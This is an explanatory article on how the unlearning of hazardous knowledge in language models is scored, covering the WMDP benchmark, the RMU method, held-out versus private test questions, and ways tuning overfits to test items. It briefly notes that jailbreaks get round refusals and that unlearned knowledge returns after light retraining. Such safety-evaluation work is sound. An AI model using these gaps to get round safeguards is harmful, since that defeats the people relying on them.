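# Private and held-out questions for scoring the unlearning of hazardous knowledge

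## What is being scored when hazardous knowledge is unlearned?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer reveals, a chosen part of what it learned. The usual target today is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of web text, which includes virology papers and hacking guides. Retraining from scratch without those texts costs too much, so researchers look for ways to edit the finished model.

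Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete particular records that its model has already learned from. A developer who worries about biological weapons has the vaguer goal of removing a whole body of knowledge, wherever in the training data it came from. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) calls the removal of particular texts "untraining" and keeps "unlearning" for the removal of a concept or a capability. To score the removal of records, an evaluator can, at least in principle, train a second model without them and compare the two. Nobody has the full list of texts that taught a model virology, so the evaluator asks the model questions instead.

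Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with specially built prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would hold up better, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak works.

An unlearning experiment needs a forget corpus of documents on the hazardous subject and a retain set of text that represents what the model should keep. The method trains on the forget corpus to identify what to remove. After training, the evaluator gives the model multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subject and on general subjects. Accuracy on the hazard questions should fall towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy on the general questions should stay the same. The general questions nearly always come from MMLU (Massive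 Multitask Language Understanding), which *ICCU* (2026) describes as roughly 14,000 test questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

Neither score means much alone. A model that answers everything at random also gets 25% on the hazard questions. Researchers therefore compare methods on both scores. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents its method as better than an older one on two models because the new method had lower hazard accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

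### The WMDP questions

The hazard questions usually come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker must take, and wrote questions that an attacker might face during those steps. Coverage of these steps is uneven. More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses in software and building tools to exploit them, and only 20 concern gathering information about a target.

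A public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge by level of hazard and wrote proxy questions for the middle level, which covers precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Suppose a bakery wants a model to forget its secret rye loaf recipe, but does not want to print the recipe in the test. It could ask how to raise a sourdough starter (a precursor), how a rival makes a similar loaf (a neighbour), or how hot the oven should be (a component). If the model fails all of these, it probably cannot reproduce the recipe either.

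Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they do not call a high-scoring model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also tested WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, using 122 biology questions that they had kept out of the public set as too sensitive.

The questions are also an imperfect proxy because some of them do not test hazardous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that raters checked 128 questions from the cybersecurity part by hand and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. The model in that study started at 58% accuracy. If it kept 58% on the 20 harmless questions and fell to guessing (25%) on the other 108, it would score about 30% overall. An overall score of 25% would then be worse than 30%, because the method would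 have destroyed some harmless knowledge. This is one team's judgement on one sample, but it is a reason not to treat every point above 25% as a failure.

These figures exist in two versions. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. An early text of the paper with the same numbers still circulates. The version that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning has 3,668 questions and a simpler method, RMU.

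### How an answer becomes a score

In the standard procedure, the evaluator gives the model a one-line introduction naming the subject, then the question, the four lettered options, and the word "Answer", with no worked examples. The model then assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's choice, so the model never writes an answer. Most teams use the same public software, the lm-evaluation-harness, because small changes in the prompt can change the result.

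*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) writes out the score:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $y_i$ is the correct letter for question $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the letter with the highest probability. The bold 1 equals one when the two letters match and zero otherwise, so the score is the share of questions for which the correct letter had the highest probability.

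The size of the top letter's lead doesn't affect the score. On the bakery's question about oven temperature, a model that puts 97% of its probability on the right letter gets one point, and so does a model that puts 28% there and 24% on each of the others. An unlearning method could therefore remove most of the model's confidence without changing the score, or change the score a lot by slightly shifting the probabilities on many questions where the top letters were nearly tied.

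Reading the letters directly also means that refusals do not affect the score. A model can turn down every hazardous request in conversation and still rank the correct option first. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut by 91.4% the rate at which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, complied with open-ended hazardous requests, but lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 49.32% to 48.01%. WMDP seems to be the better measure here of whether the facts are still in the model, because an attacker who has narrowed a problem to a few candidates could still use the model to choose among them.

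### RMU, the reference method

Li and colleagues published RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) alongside the benchmark, and later papers still use it as the standard for comparison. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that the activations at one layer become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on ordinary text.

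The training minimises a sum of two losses. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget corpus, $x_f$ is a text drawn from it, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in that text. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations at the chosen layer, $\ell$, when the model in training processes token $t$. The program picks the direction of the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ at random at the start and never changes it, and the number $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. The double bars with the small 2s denote squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over texts. Training pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards one fixed and meaningless point.

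The retain loss has the same shape:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary text, $x_r$ is a piece of it, and $L_r$ is the length of that piece in tokens. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the activations of an unmodified copy of the original model, so this term penalises any departure from the original on ordinary text. The total loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of preservation relative to forgetting. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$, after a search in which they compared runs by WMDP and MMLU accuracy. Training updates only the chosen layer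 and the two before it. When training covers two subjects, the updates alternate between them.

The explanation for why this works rests partly on observation. CUT, the method's predecessor, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. After further tests, Li and colleagues concluded that the direction had no effect and that the size of the activations caused the damage, because later layers could not process them. They therefore used a random vector instead.

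The choice of texts matters as much as the formula. RMU does not train on the WMDP questions, because Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove a whole field from a limited sample of it. But the biology forget corpus consists of papers that the question writers had worked from, so its content is close to that of the test. They built the cybersecurity corpus by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents, for keywords and filtering the results with another language model. *SHRED* (2026) measured the overlap crudely, by checking whether any long word from each correct answer appeared in the corpus. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A large part of the cybersecurity score therefore depends on knowledge that the forget corpus does not contain.

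Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also gathered safe biology and computing texts, but found that RMU performed better without them, because training on such closely related material tended to restore the knowledge that the forget loss had removed.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, which is 84% of the way to guessing, and on MMLU from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy on the chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%, as expected, because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Within MMLU, accuracy fell much further on virology, from 52.4% to 25.9%, and on computer security, from 65.0% to 45.0%. These two subjects make up only 266 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so even a total collapse in both would barely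 change the average.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

RMU's 2024 result on Zephyr-7B is easy to reproduce but hard to improve on. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still describes Zephyr-7B with MMLU as the standard WMDP set-up, although the model dates from 2023. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers the model's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47% without changing any weights, and MMLU falls by less than a point. It takes its comparison figures from the 2024 paper, and being able to reuse those figures is one reason so many teams stay with the old model.

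Results on other models are less clear. Ataee and Triantafillou ran twelve methods on four models. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya ran five methods on two models in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a mid-sized Qwen model. The table gives the figures for RMU, in per cent.

| Model | Hazard questions | Hazard accuracy | MMLU | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
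| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 65.9 → 31.7 | 58.7 → 57.6 | Diamant and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 64.5 → 27.4 | 60.2 → 51.1 | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| Llama-3-8B | Biology | 69.1 → 25.0 | 60.1 → 40.2 | Diamant and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 69.8 → 32.9 | 66.3 → 64.3 | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Cybersecurity | 58.3 → 47.9 | 78.8 → 78.2 | *Distance Is Not Enough* |
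| Qwen3-32B | Biology | 81.5 → 83.0 | 80.8 → 81.8 | Ataee and Triantafillou |

The same method on the same model lowered MMLU by one point in two laboratories and by nine in a third, so a published score depends on the implementation and its settings as much as on the method. The bottom row is somewhat suspect for the same reason. Ten of the twelve methods left Qwen3-32B's biology score within two points of its original value. One of them was gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget corpus and should damage any model if pushed hard enough. It seems more likely that the settings were too weak for a model of that size than that the model is unusually resistant to unlearning.

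Gradient ascent also shows why the second score is needed. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered biology accuracy to 24.7%, further than RMU did, but it lowered MMLU to 26.9% as well, so the model had lost nearly all of its knowledge, not just the hazardous part.

Diamant and colleagues looked for subtler damage. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in each subject, as close as possible in topic to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B answered 98% of the biology set correctly before RMU and 47% after, while its MMLU score hardly changed. No human expert checked the biology questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall of that size is consistent with what happened to scores on MMLU's virology questions in 2024.

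A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. When Ataee and Triantafillou trained the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B a little further, its biology accuracy rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost exactly the original level. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed the main families of gradient-based methods and concluded that none makes a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. In their view, WMDP and similar tests measure suppressed behaviour well but cannot certify that knowledge has been removed.

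### Held-out and private

All of these scores come from questions that anyone can download, and a team can run them as often as it likes while it is still adjusting its method. There are two ways to restrict that, and people often confuse them. A held-out question is one that played no part in tuning: its score did not guide the training, the settings, the stopping point or the choice among saved versions of the model (checkpoints). A private question is one that its owners have not published. The first property concerns how a team used the question, and the second concerns who can read it. A question can have either, both or neither, as with the bakery's rye loaf:

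| | Published | Private |
|---|---|---|
| **Used in tuning** | "Which flour goes into the starter?" is on a public list. The engineers score every checkpoint on it and stop training when accuracy nears 25%. | "How hot is the oven?" sits in the bakery's locked file. The bakery scores every checkpoint on it and tells the engineers which one did best. |
| **Held out** | "How long does the dough rest?" is on the public list, but the engineers set it aside at the start and score it once, after fixing the method. | "Which spice goes in last?" sits in the locked file. The bakery scores it once, on the finished model. |

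The confusion does harm in the top right cell. Nobody outside the bakery has read the oven question, but the engineers used it to choose their model, so the final score on it will make the model look better than it is. A question in the bottom left cell can give a sound measurement even though it is public, provided the engineers didn't use it while developing the model. Outsiders have to take that largely on trust.

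Li and colleagues use both terms for their 122 sensitive questions, which they call a "held-out set of private questions". Elsewhere in the paper, they held out questions that anyone could download. To check whether RMU had only masked the knowledge, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations. They trained it on half of the public biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half.

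A test's owner may withhold questions to protect the measurement or to protect the public, and the two reasons lead to different sets of questions. To protect the measurement, the owner can use entirely harmless questions, draw them at random from the same pool as the public ones, and publish them once the test is over. Questions withheld to protect the public are those that would help someone cause harm. Experts pick them because they are unlike the rest, and they remain unsafe to release after the test ends. Keeping these questions secret does not by itself protect the measurement, since the owner can still tune on them.

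Withholding questions has a drawback in both cases, and that drawback was part of the reason for building WMDP. Li and colleagues complained that AI companies and governments kept their hazard tests private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop remedies. They responded with a public benchmark that left out the most dangerous items. They withheld the 122 biology questions to protect the public, and only later used them as a test.

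## How do test questions influence the tuning of an unlearning method?

Test questions can influence an unlearning method even when nobody cheats. A team may download a forget corpus that someone else built from the questions' sources, or rerun the benchmark after every change and keep the changes that helped. In both cases, the final score will probably be better than the method would get on new questions about the same subject. Blocking these different routes requires different splits, and keeping the questions secret is often not enough.

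The risk is greater because so much research relies on a few tests. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of unlearning research. They found that 82% scored methods on one set of questions to forget and another to retain. Almost half used one of five benchmarks, and 31% used either WMDP or TOFU, a test about invented authors. Papers using the five benchmarks received over 80% of the citations. They admit that the list may not represent the field. Still, if many teams tune on the same questions, a quirk of those questions can mislead all of them.

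Thaker and colleagues argue that a benchmark without held-out questions encourages this kind of fitting. When the goal is to remove a whole subject rather than listed texts, the test questions in practice define what to remove. Lowering accuracy on a fixed list of questions is also much easier than making a model behave as if it had never been trained on the subject, so a team under pressure to publish will tend to settle for lowering accuracy.

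### A forget corpus built from the questions' sources

The WMDP questions influenced RMU's forget corpora, although Li and colleagues did not assume access to the questions when they designed the method. The influence is most direct in biology, where the corpus consists of the papers that the question writers used as sources. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases related to the benchmark's topics. They then used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, to rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks, and kept only passages that scored 9 or more. The questions also indirectly influence the work of any later team that uses these corpora, even if the team never reads the questions.

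A developer who wants to remove a dangerous subject can reasonably ask the experts who wrote the test questions for the most relevant papers. But a low score then mainly shows that the method removed what those papers contain, and is weaker evidence about the rest of the subject.

To keep test questions from influencing tuning through the corpus, the evaluator has to take some papers out of the corpus and test on the questions that came from them. Holding out a random sample of questions isn't enough, because the papers behind those questions stay in the corpus. A private question has the same problem if it was written from a paper in the corpus.

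Another option is to build the corpus independently of the test. Li and colleagues did something close to this in three smaller benchmarks, where the model has to forget economics, law or physics. They took the forget corpora from openly licensed textbooks and the test questions from MMLU. RMU greatly reduced accuracy on the physics questions, with only small changes in mathematics and in MMLU overall. So RMU can work on at least one subject without a corpus made from the question writers' own reading.

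### How much of the test the corpora cover

What a low score means depends partly on how much the corpora overlap with the answers. *SHRED* checked for this overlap by matching keywords of seven or more characters, and found matches for 92.9% of biology answers and 46.1% of cybersecurity answers. The same check matched nearly 100% of the questions in both subjects, because technical prose contains many words of that length.

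The *SHRED* team read the first five answer matches in cybersecurity to check whether the passages taught anything useful for the questions. Four matches were coincidences. In one, the corpus mentioned the address of a network card, while the question concerned a memory address. The fifth passage was useful, but it contained a command with the same pattern as the answer rather than the answer itself. From these five matches, the team estimated that the corpus teaches 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

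With one genuine match in only five examples, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. At the upper end, the corpus would cover a third of the cybersecurity questions. The keyword check can also miss real overlap, since an answer made of short words, acronyms or numbers never counts as a match. Nobody inspected the biology matches, but much of that overlap is probably real, given where the papers came from.

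RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 15.8 points, from 44.0% to 28.2%. If the corpus teaches the answers to 15% of these questions, and the model originally answered all of those correctly, falling to guessing on them would lower its overall accuracy by 0.15 × 75, or about 11 points. On these assumptions, part of the fall must come from questions that the corpus does not answer. If the model instead started at its average accuracy of 44% on the covered questions, they would account for only about 3 points. *SHRED*'s method, which targets specific content in the corpus, lowered cybersecurity accuracy by about 3 to 5 points.

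RMU also lowered scores by about the same proportion in both subjects, 84% of the way to guessing in biology and 83% in cybersecurity, despite the difference in overlap. This suggests that closeness between corpus and questions was not the main reason for its low biology score. The evidence is not conclusive, because a search over settings could have evened out the two results.

But lower accuracy on questions outside the corpus does not necessarily mean that a method has generalised in the way a developer wants. Some cybersecurity questions ask what a short program will output. A method can lower accuracy on those by damaging the model's ability to follow code, without removing any hazardous fact. *SHRED* also distinguishes removed knowledge from broader disruption, and RMU's 20-point loss on MMLU's computer security questions is consistent with broader disruption.

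A retraining experiment also suggests that much of the knowledge survived. Li and colleagues applied an early version of their method to Mistral-7B. When they then trained the model on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. If the corpus contains few of the answers, the model could not have learned most of them there, so they were probably still in its weights.

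The biology questions are a weak test of generalisation because the corpus covers them so closely. It covers the cybersecurity questions less closely, but a low score on them may reflect general damage to the model. An evaluator could learn more from both sets by separating the questions that the corpus answers from those it doesn't, and reporting the accuracy for each group.

### Settings and stopping points chosen by benchmark accuracy

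RMU needs different settings for different models, and there is no formula for choosing them. For the larger Yi-34B, Li and colleagues moved from layer 7 to layer 15 and raised the target distance $c$ from 6.5 to 300. Across three models, they used weights on the retain loss ranging from 350 to 1600. They searched over layers from the third to the last and over training runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates.

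Li and colleagues also searched over settings for the older methods in their comparison, with 36 combinations for LLMU, 18 for SCRUB and 36 for SSD. They compared the runs by plotting accuracy on the first release of WMDP against accuracy on MMLU. They do not say which score they used to choose the final settings, and they do not describe separate questions for that purpose.

Every method had some tuning, so the comparison is not obviously unfair to any of them, but all the scores can still be too high. A run may score best partly through luck on these particular questions, and such luck can contribute more when a team compares more runs.

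Test questions can also influence when training stops. LLMU usually stops when the loss on the forget corpus reaches a preset limit, which requires no test questions. Li and colleagues instead used a fixed number of steps and tried 500, 750 and 1,000. Choosing among the three requires a criterion, and benchmark accuracy is the obvious one.

A random held-out split works well for tuning an unlearning method, because the questions affect the choice of settings only through the scores. A team can choose its settings on one half of the questions, freeze them, and score the other half once. Keeping the questions private does not help if their owner reports a score after every run. The team also needs held-out general questions, because choosing the run with the best MMLU score likewise overstates the ability the model retains.

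Some methods may need less tuning. In *SHRED*, the proposed method kept the model's general ability on TOFU within 0.02 of its plateau over tens of thousands of extra steps, so stopping late did little harm. The choice of learning rate still mattered on WMDP, where higher rates lowered cybersecurity accuracy further but made MMLU accuracy collapse.

### Training on the questions themselves

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) is the clearest case of training on the test. It uses a small language model to invent unlearning losses, the formulas that training minimises. The model first writes ten losses as code. A program trains a copy of the target model with each loss and scores the result, weighting forgetting and retained ability equally. The language model then receives the code and scores of the best losses and writes improved versions. Each run tests 65 losses over three rounds.

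For WMDP, Batorski and Swoboda use the biology questions as the forget set, complete with their answer options. They measure forgetting by accuracy on the same biology questions. The best loss from the search was the average of

$$1.5\,\Delta_f - \Delta_r$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the change since the start of training in the log-probability the model gives to the correct option on a hazard question. $\Delta_r$ is the same change for the right answer to a prompt from the retain set. Minimising the loss lowers the probability of the correct option on hazard questions and raises that of the right answer on retain-set prompts.

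The search therefore trained on the test questions and also used them to choose the loss and the number of training steps, which was set separately for each candidate loss. The new loss lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 73% to 25% on biology and from 65% to 53% on MMLU. The strongest existing method in the comparison also reached 25% on biology but left MMLU at 44%. The new loss looks better on these figures, but they are little evidence of how well it would remove biology knowledge that the questions do not mention.

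The case is less extreme than it first appears, because the chosen loss ran for 300 steps with a batch size of one. If each step used one question, the model trained on at most 300 of the 1,273 biology questions. Accuracy on the other 973 or more would show whether training on some questions affected the model's answers to others, but Batorski and Swoboda report a single figure for all 1,273. Even the untrained questions were not fully held out, because the search had used every question to choose the loss.

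They checked whether the loss was overfitted to the benchmark by taking a loss that the search had found on TOFU and applying it to WMDP without changes. Biology accuracy fell to 33% and MMLU stayed at 62%. The search scored losses by averaging forgetting and MMLU accuracy. On that measure, this loss scores 0.645, compared with 0.64 for the loss chosen on WMDP. The two formulas differ only in the weight on forgetting, which is 1.2 in one and 1.5 in the other.

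This is good evidence that the formula is not specific to WMDP, but it does not address the training data, because the transferred loss still trains on the biology questions. The relearning test has a similar weakness. Batorski and Swoboda retrained the unlearned model on a fifth of the forget set and found that accuracy on the biology questions barely recovered for about 800 steps. The forget set consists of questions, so this tests recovery from a sample of the benchmark, not from the papers or manuals that an attacker might use.

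A private split completely prevents a team from training on the test questions, since the team never receives them. A public held-out split also guards against memorising individual questions, provided the team doesn't use it during tuning. Neither split is sufficient if its questions have the same format as those used for tuning, because a model can learn to do badly on any four-option biology question and so fail the held-out ones without having lost the facts.

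### Choosing internal features by their response to the questions

RMU uses a random direction, so it needs no questions to find its target. Other methods locate the parts of the model that handle hazardous knowledge. Some do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active "features" chosen from many thousands. A feature may respond mainly to one recognisable topic, such as bread. An engineer who wants the model to forget baking could find the baking features and switch them off.

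To find the features to switch off, the engineer needs texts about baking. The engineer might use the test questions, because the features that respond to them are the most likely to change the score. But with thousands of features and perhaps a thousand questions, some features will respond to incidental details of the test, such as one writer's favourite phrase. Switching those off could lower the score without removing the model's knowledge of baking.

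Thaker and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a linear classifier on top of LLaMA-2-7B to recognise hazardous questions. After training on the WMDP corpora, the classifier did no better than guessing, probably because scraped articles look so unlike multiple-choice questions. They therefore split the WMDP and MMLU questions in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hazardous questions, with lower accuracy meaning more forgetting.

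| Questions | Original model | RMU | Classifier, all questions | Classifier, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 40.5 | 39.8 |
| Chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 34.8 |

The classifier did at least as well on the held-out half as on the full set, so it had not merely memorised its training questions. It may still have learned to tell WMDP's style from MMLU's, because both halves contain the same two styles. Thaker and colleagues are themselves cautious about the result, partly because the classifier needs access to the questions to work.

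The same limitation would apply to selected features. A random held-out split would detect features that respond to quirks of particular questions, but not features that respond to the style of the whole benchmark. To detect the latter, the evaluator needs hazard questions in another style and harmless questions in the style of WMDP.

### Filters written after reading the questions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks dangerous prompts or censors answers. Such a filter is easy to design for a particular test after reading its questions, as Thaker and colleagues showed by building one for TOFU. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, and every pair was supposed to contain the author's full name. Their filter searches each question and answer for names on the forget list and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

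This simple search blocked every forget question when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors, and 99.7% when it was 10%. The one failure was a pair that gave only the author's last name. The filter left the retained answers untouched. By these figures, the filter solves the benchmark almost perfectly, but a user could get around it by describing an author without using the author's name.

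The WMDP example was accidental. ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts), a method from 2024, uses a classifier to spot hazardous questions and then distorts their numerical form before the model processes them. The first version of the work trained the classifier on the test questions instead of the forget corpus. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to rely on a line naming the subject, which the evaluation software adds to the start of each prompt. The MMLU subjects used for retention generally included the word "college", as in "college biology", while the WMDP subjects did not. The classifier separated the two sets perfectly with this line, but its accuracy fell to 37% without it, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

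An ordinary held-out split would probably not have revealed the shortcut. The software adds the same kind of line to every question, so the classifier would have done just as well on a random, unseen half. A private split would have stopped the developers from training on its questions, but another classifier could still learn the same cue from public examples. To detect this kind of fitting, a test needs questions in a different format, or at least without the added line.

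Filters are still a legitimate approach. Thaker and colleagues point out that filters can work very well in practice, sometimes better than changing the model's weights, and that a company could train one on real user requests. A rule against looking at any queries would exclude useful protections. It makes more sense to let developers study some questions and score the filter on others that look different.

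### What Thaker and colleagues recommend

Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and a held-out set in formats that developers have not seen. This is stricter than a random split, and the ECO case shows why it is needed. They also want reviewers to check whether a method could work beyond the published questions.

Thaker and colleagues' other proposals are harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. They want benchmarks to specify exactly which data to remove, and suggest concentrating on data added in a late, separate round of training. An evaluator can then train another model without that data for comparison. This would give a much clearer standard of success, but a model has usually learned its virology earlier, during the main training. They would call removing such a general topic "censorship" or "alignment" instead of unlearning. Changing the name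 would clarify the goal, but a developer would still need to measure the result.

A held-out set also does not help if researchers ignore it. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that Thaker and colleagues include among the five popular benchmarks, comes with a separate test set. But they found two papers from 2024 that claimed successful unlearning based on results on the data used for training.

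## What did WMDP's 122 private questions show?

WMDP's public questions are stand-ins for more dangerous ones, so a low score on them is reassuring only if the model has also lost the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this on a small scale with 122 withheld biology questions. Unlearning lowered accuracy on these about as far as on the public ones. This is fairly good evidence that RMU's effect reaches beyond the published questions, but much weaker evidence that the public score is free of overfitting.

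### How the questions came to be private

Experts in each field first flagged any question they considered sensitive, based on their own view of how an attack might happen, and Li and colleagues immediately dropped those questions. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those subjects. Cybersecurity questions did not get this second check. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the benchmark against two sets of US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations.

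The private set is a by-product of this process. The writers aimed for the middle level of hazard, and the reviewers removed biology questions they thought were too hazardous. Many of the 122 are therefore probably just above the reviewers' limit, well short of the step-by-step weapon instructions at the top of the scale. The set also can't cover topics the writers avoided. For example, Li and colleagues limited what the benchmark covers about releasing a pandemic pathogen. If nobody drafted further questions on that topic, the private set has none either.

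It is hard to tell how much more hazardous the private questions are. Li and colleagues don't report a common scale for rating sensitivity, how often the two extra experts agreed, or how the 122 questions divide among the six biology topics. A cautious reviewer may have flagged a question that differed little from one a colleague let through. The reviewers checked chemistry just as closely, but Li and colleagues mention no private chemistry set.

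### The test

Li and colleagues scored models on both sets of questions before and after unlearning, using the standard multiple-choice procedure. If WMDP is a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, the two scores should rise and fall together.

The first version of the paper reports the test on two models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, with the early method CUT. The seventh version reports it on Zephyr-7B alone, with RMU. It still refers to "both models", probably a leftover from the first version, and gives no reason for dropping Yi-34B. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the public biology questions in each case.

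| Version of the paper | Model | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| First | Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Seventh | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7 | 31.2 |

The two Zephyr-7B rows aren't strictly comparable, because the public biology set shrank from 1,520 questions to 1,273 between the versions. The private set had 122 questions in both.

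Li and colleagues show the private scores in a chart and describe them in the text only as "similar" to the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They don't define "similar", and with 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by about eight points in either direction.

The scores before unlearning also matter, because a score near 25% afterwards would have shown nothing if Zephyr-7B had been guessing on the private questions from the start. Before unlearning, it did about as well on them as on the public questions, nearly two thirds of which it answered correctly. So a small model that anyone could download could already pick the right answer to many of the questions that experts thought too dangerous to publish. This is less alarming than it sounds because, as Li and colleagues note, many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that the models had probably seen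 in training. Picking one answer out of four is also much easier than producing it unaided.

### How far the result supports WMDP as a proxy

Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge". The benchmark's design depends on this. They expected, for instance, that removing the precursors to dangerous knowledge would also remove much of that knowledge, and the private questions are their only direct test of this.

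Scores on the public and private questions fell together with both CUT and RMU. An unlearning method could instead have removed the openly discussed background to a subject and left the sensitive details in place. The agreement between the two methods is useful because they chose their targets differently. CUT built its steering directions from prompts containing the names of WMDP's biology topics, and the private questions presumably fell under the same topics. RMU uses no topic names, yet its two scores still fell together.

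CUT seems to have impaired Zephyr-7B on virology and the hazardous topics, rather than on all multiple-choice questions about biology. In the MMLU results from the first version of the paper, the model's accuracy on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its accuracy on college biology hardly changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. Its accuracy also fell on both the public and private hazard questions.

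This may be good enough for a developer who only wants the dangerous knowledge gone, but it makes the result harder to extend to other methods. A method that removes virology knowledge wholesale will also remove the sensitive parts. A more precise method, which keeps the harmless virology, might also keep sensitive details that its forget corpus didn't contain. Li and colleagues call for more precise methods, and the proxy most needs testing on those.

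The small number of models is also a serious limitation. Li and colleagues test whether the two scores correlate, but the seventh version has only two measurements, one before unlearning and one after, and a straight line passes through any two points. The first version has four, but they form two clusters, two from models that had knowledge of the subject and two from models that had apparently lost it.

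In the first version, the three older unlearning methods left Zephyr-7B with public biology scores of 59.5% (LLMU), 55.2% (SSD) and about 45% (SCRUB), but Li and colleagues don't report private scores for any of them. If those scores had agreed with the public ones, there would be some reason to trust WMDP to rank methods that remove only part of the knowledge. The evidence covers only models that did well on both sets and models that were close to guessing on both.

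The private questions probably also share sources with the biology forget corpus. A single paper may well have supplied one question that passed review and another that failed, and Li and colleagues don't say that they removed the papers behind the 122 from the corpus. If they left them in, the private questions are a weak test of knowledge from other sources. The private and public questions probably share writers too, and therefore habits of phrasing that a method could exploit.

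It would also be wrong to apply the result to cybersecurity, which has no private questions and whose forget corpus resembles its questions much less closely.

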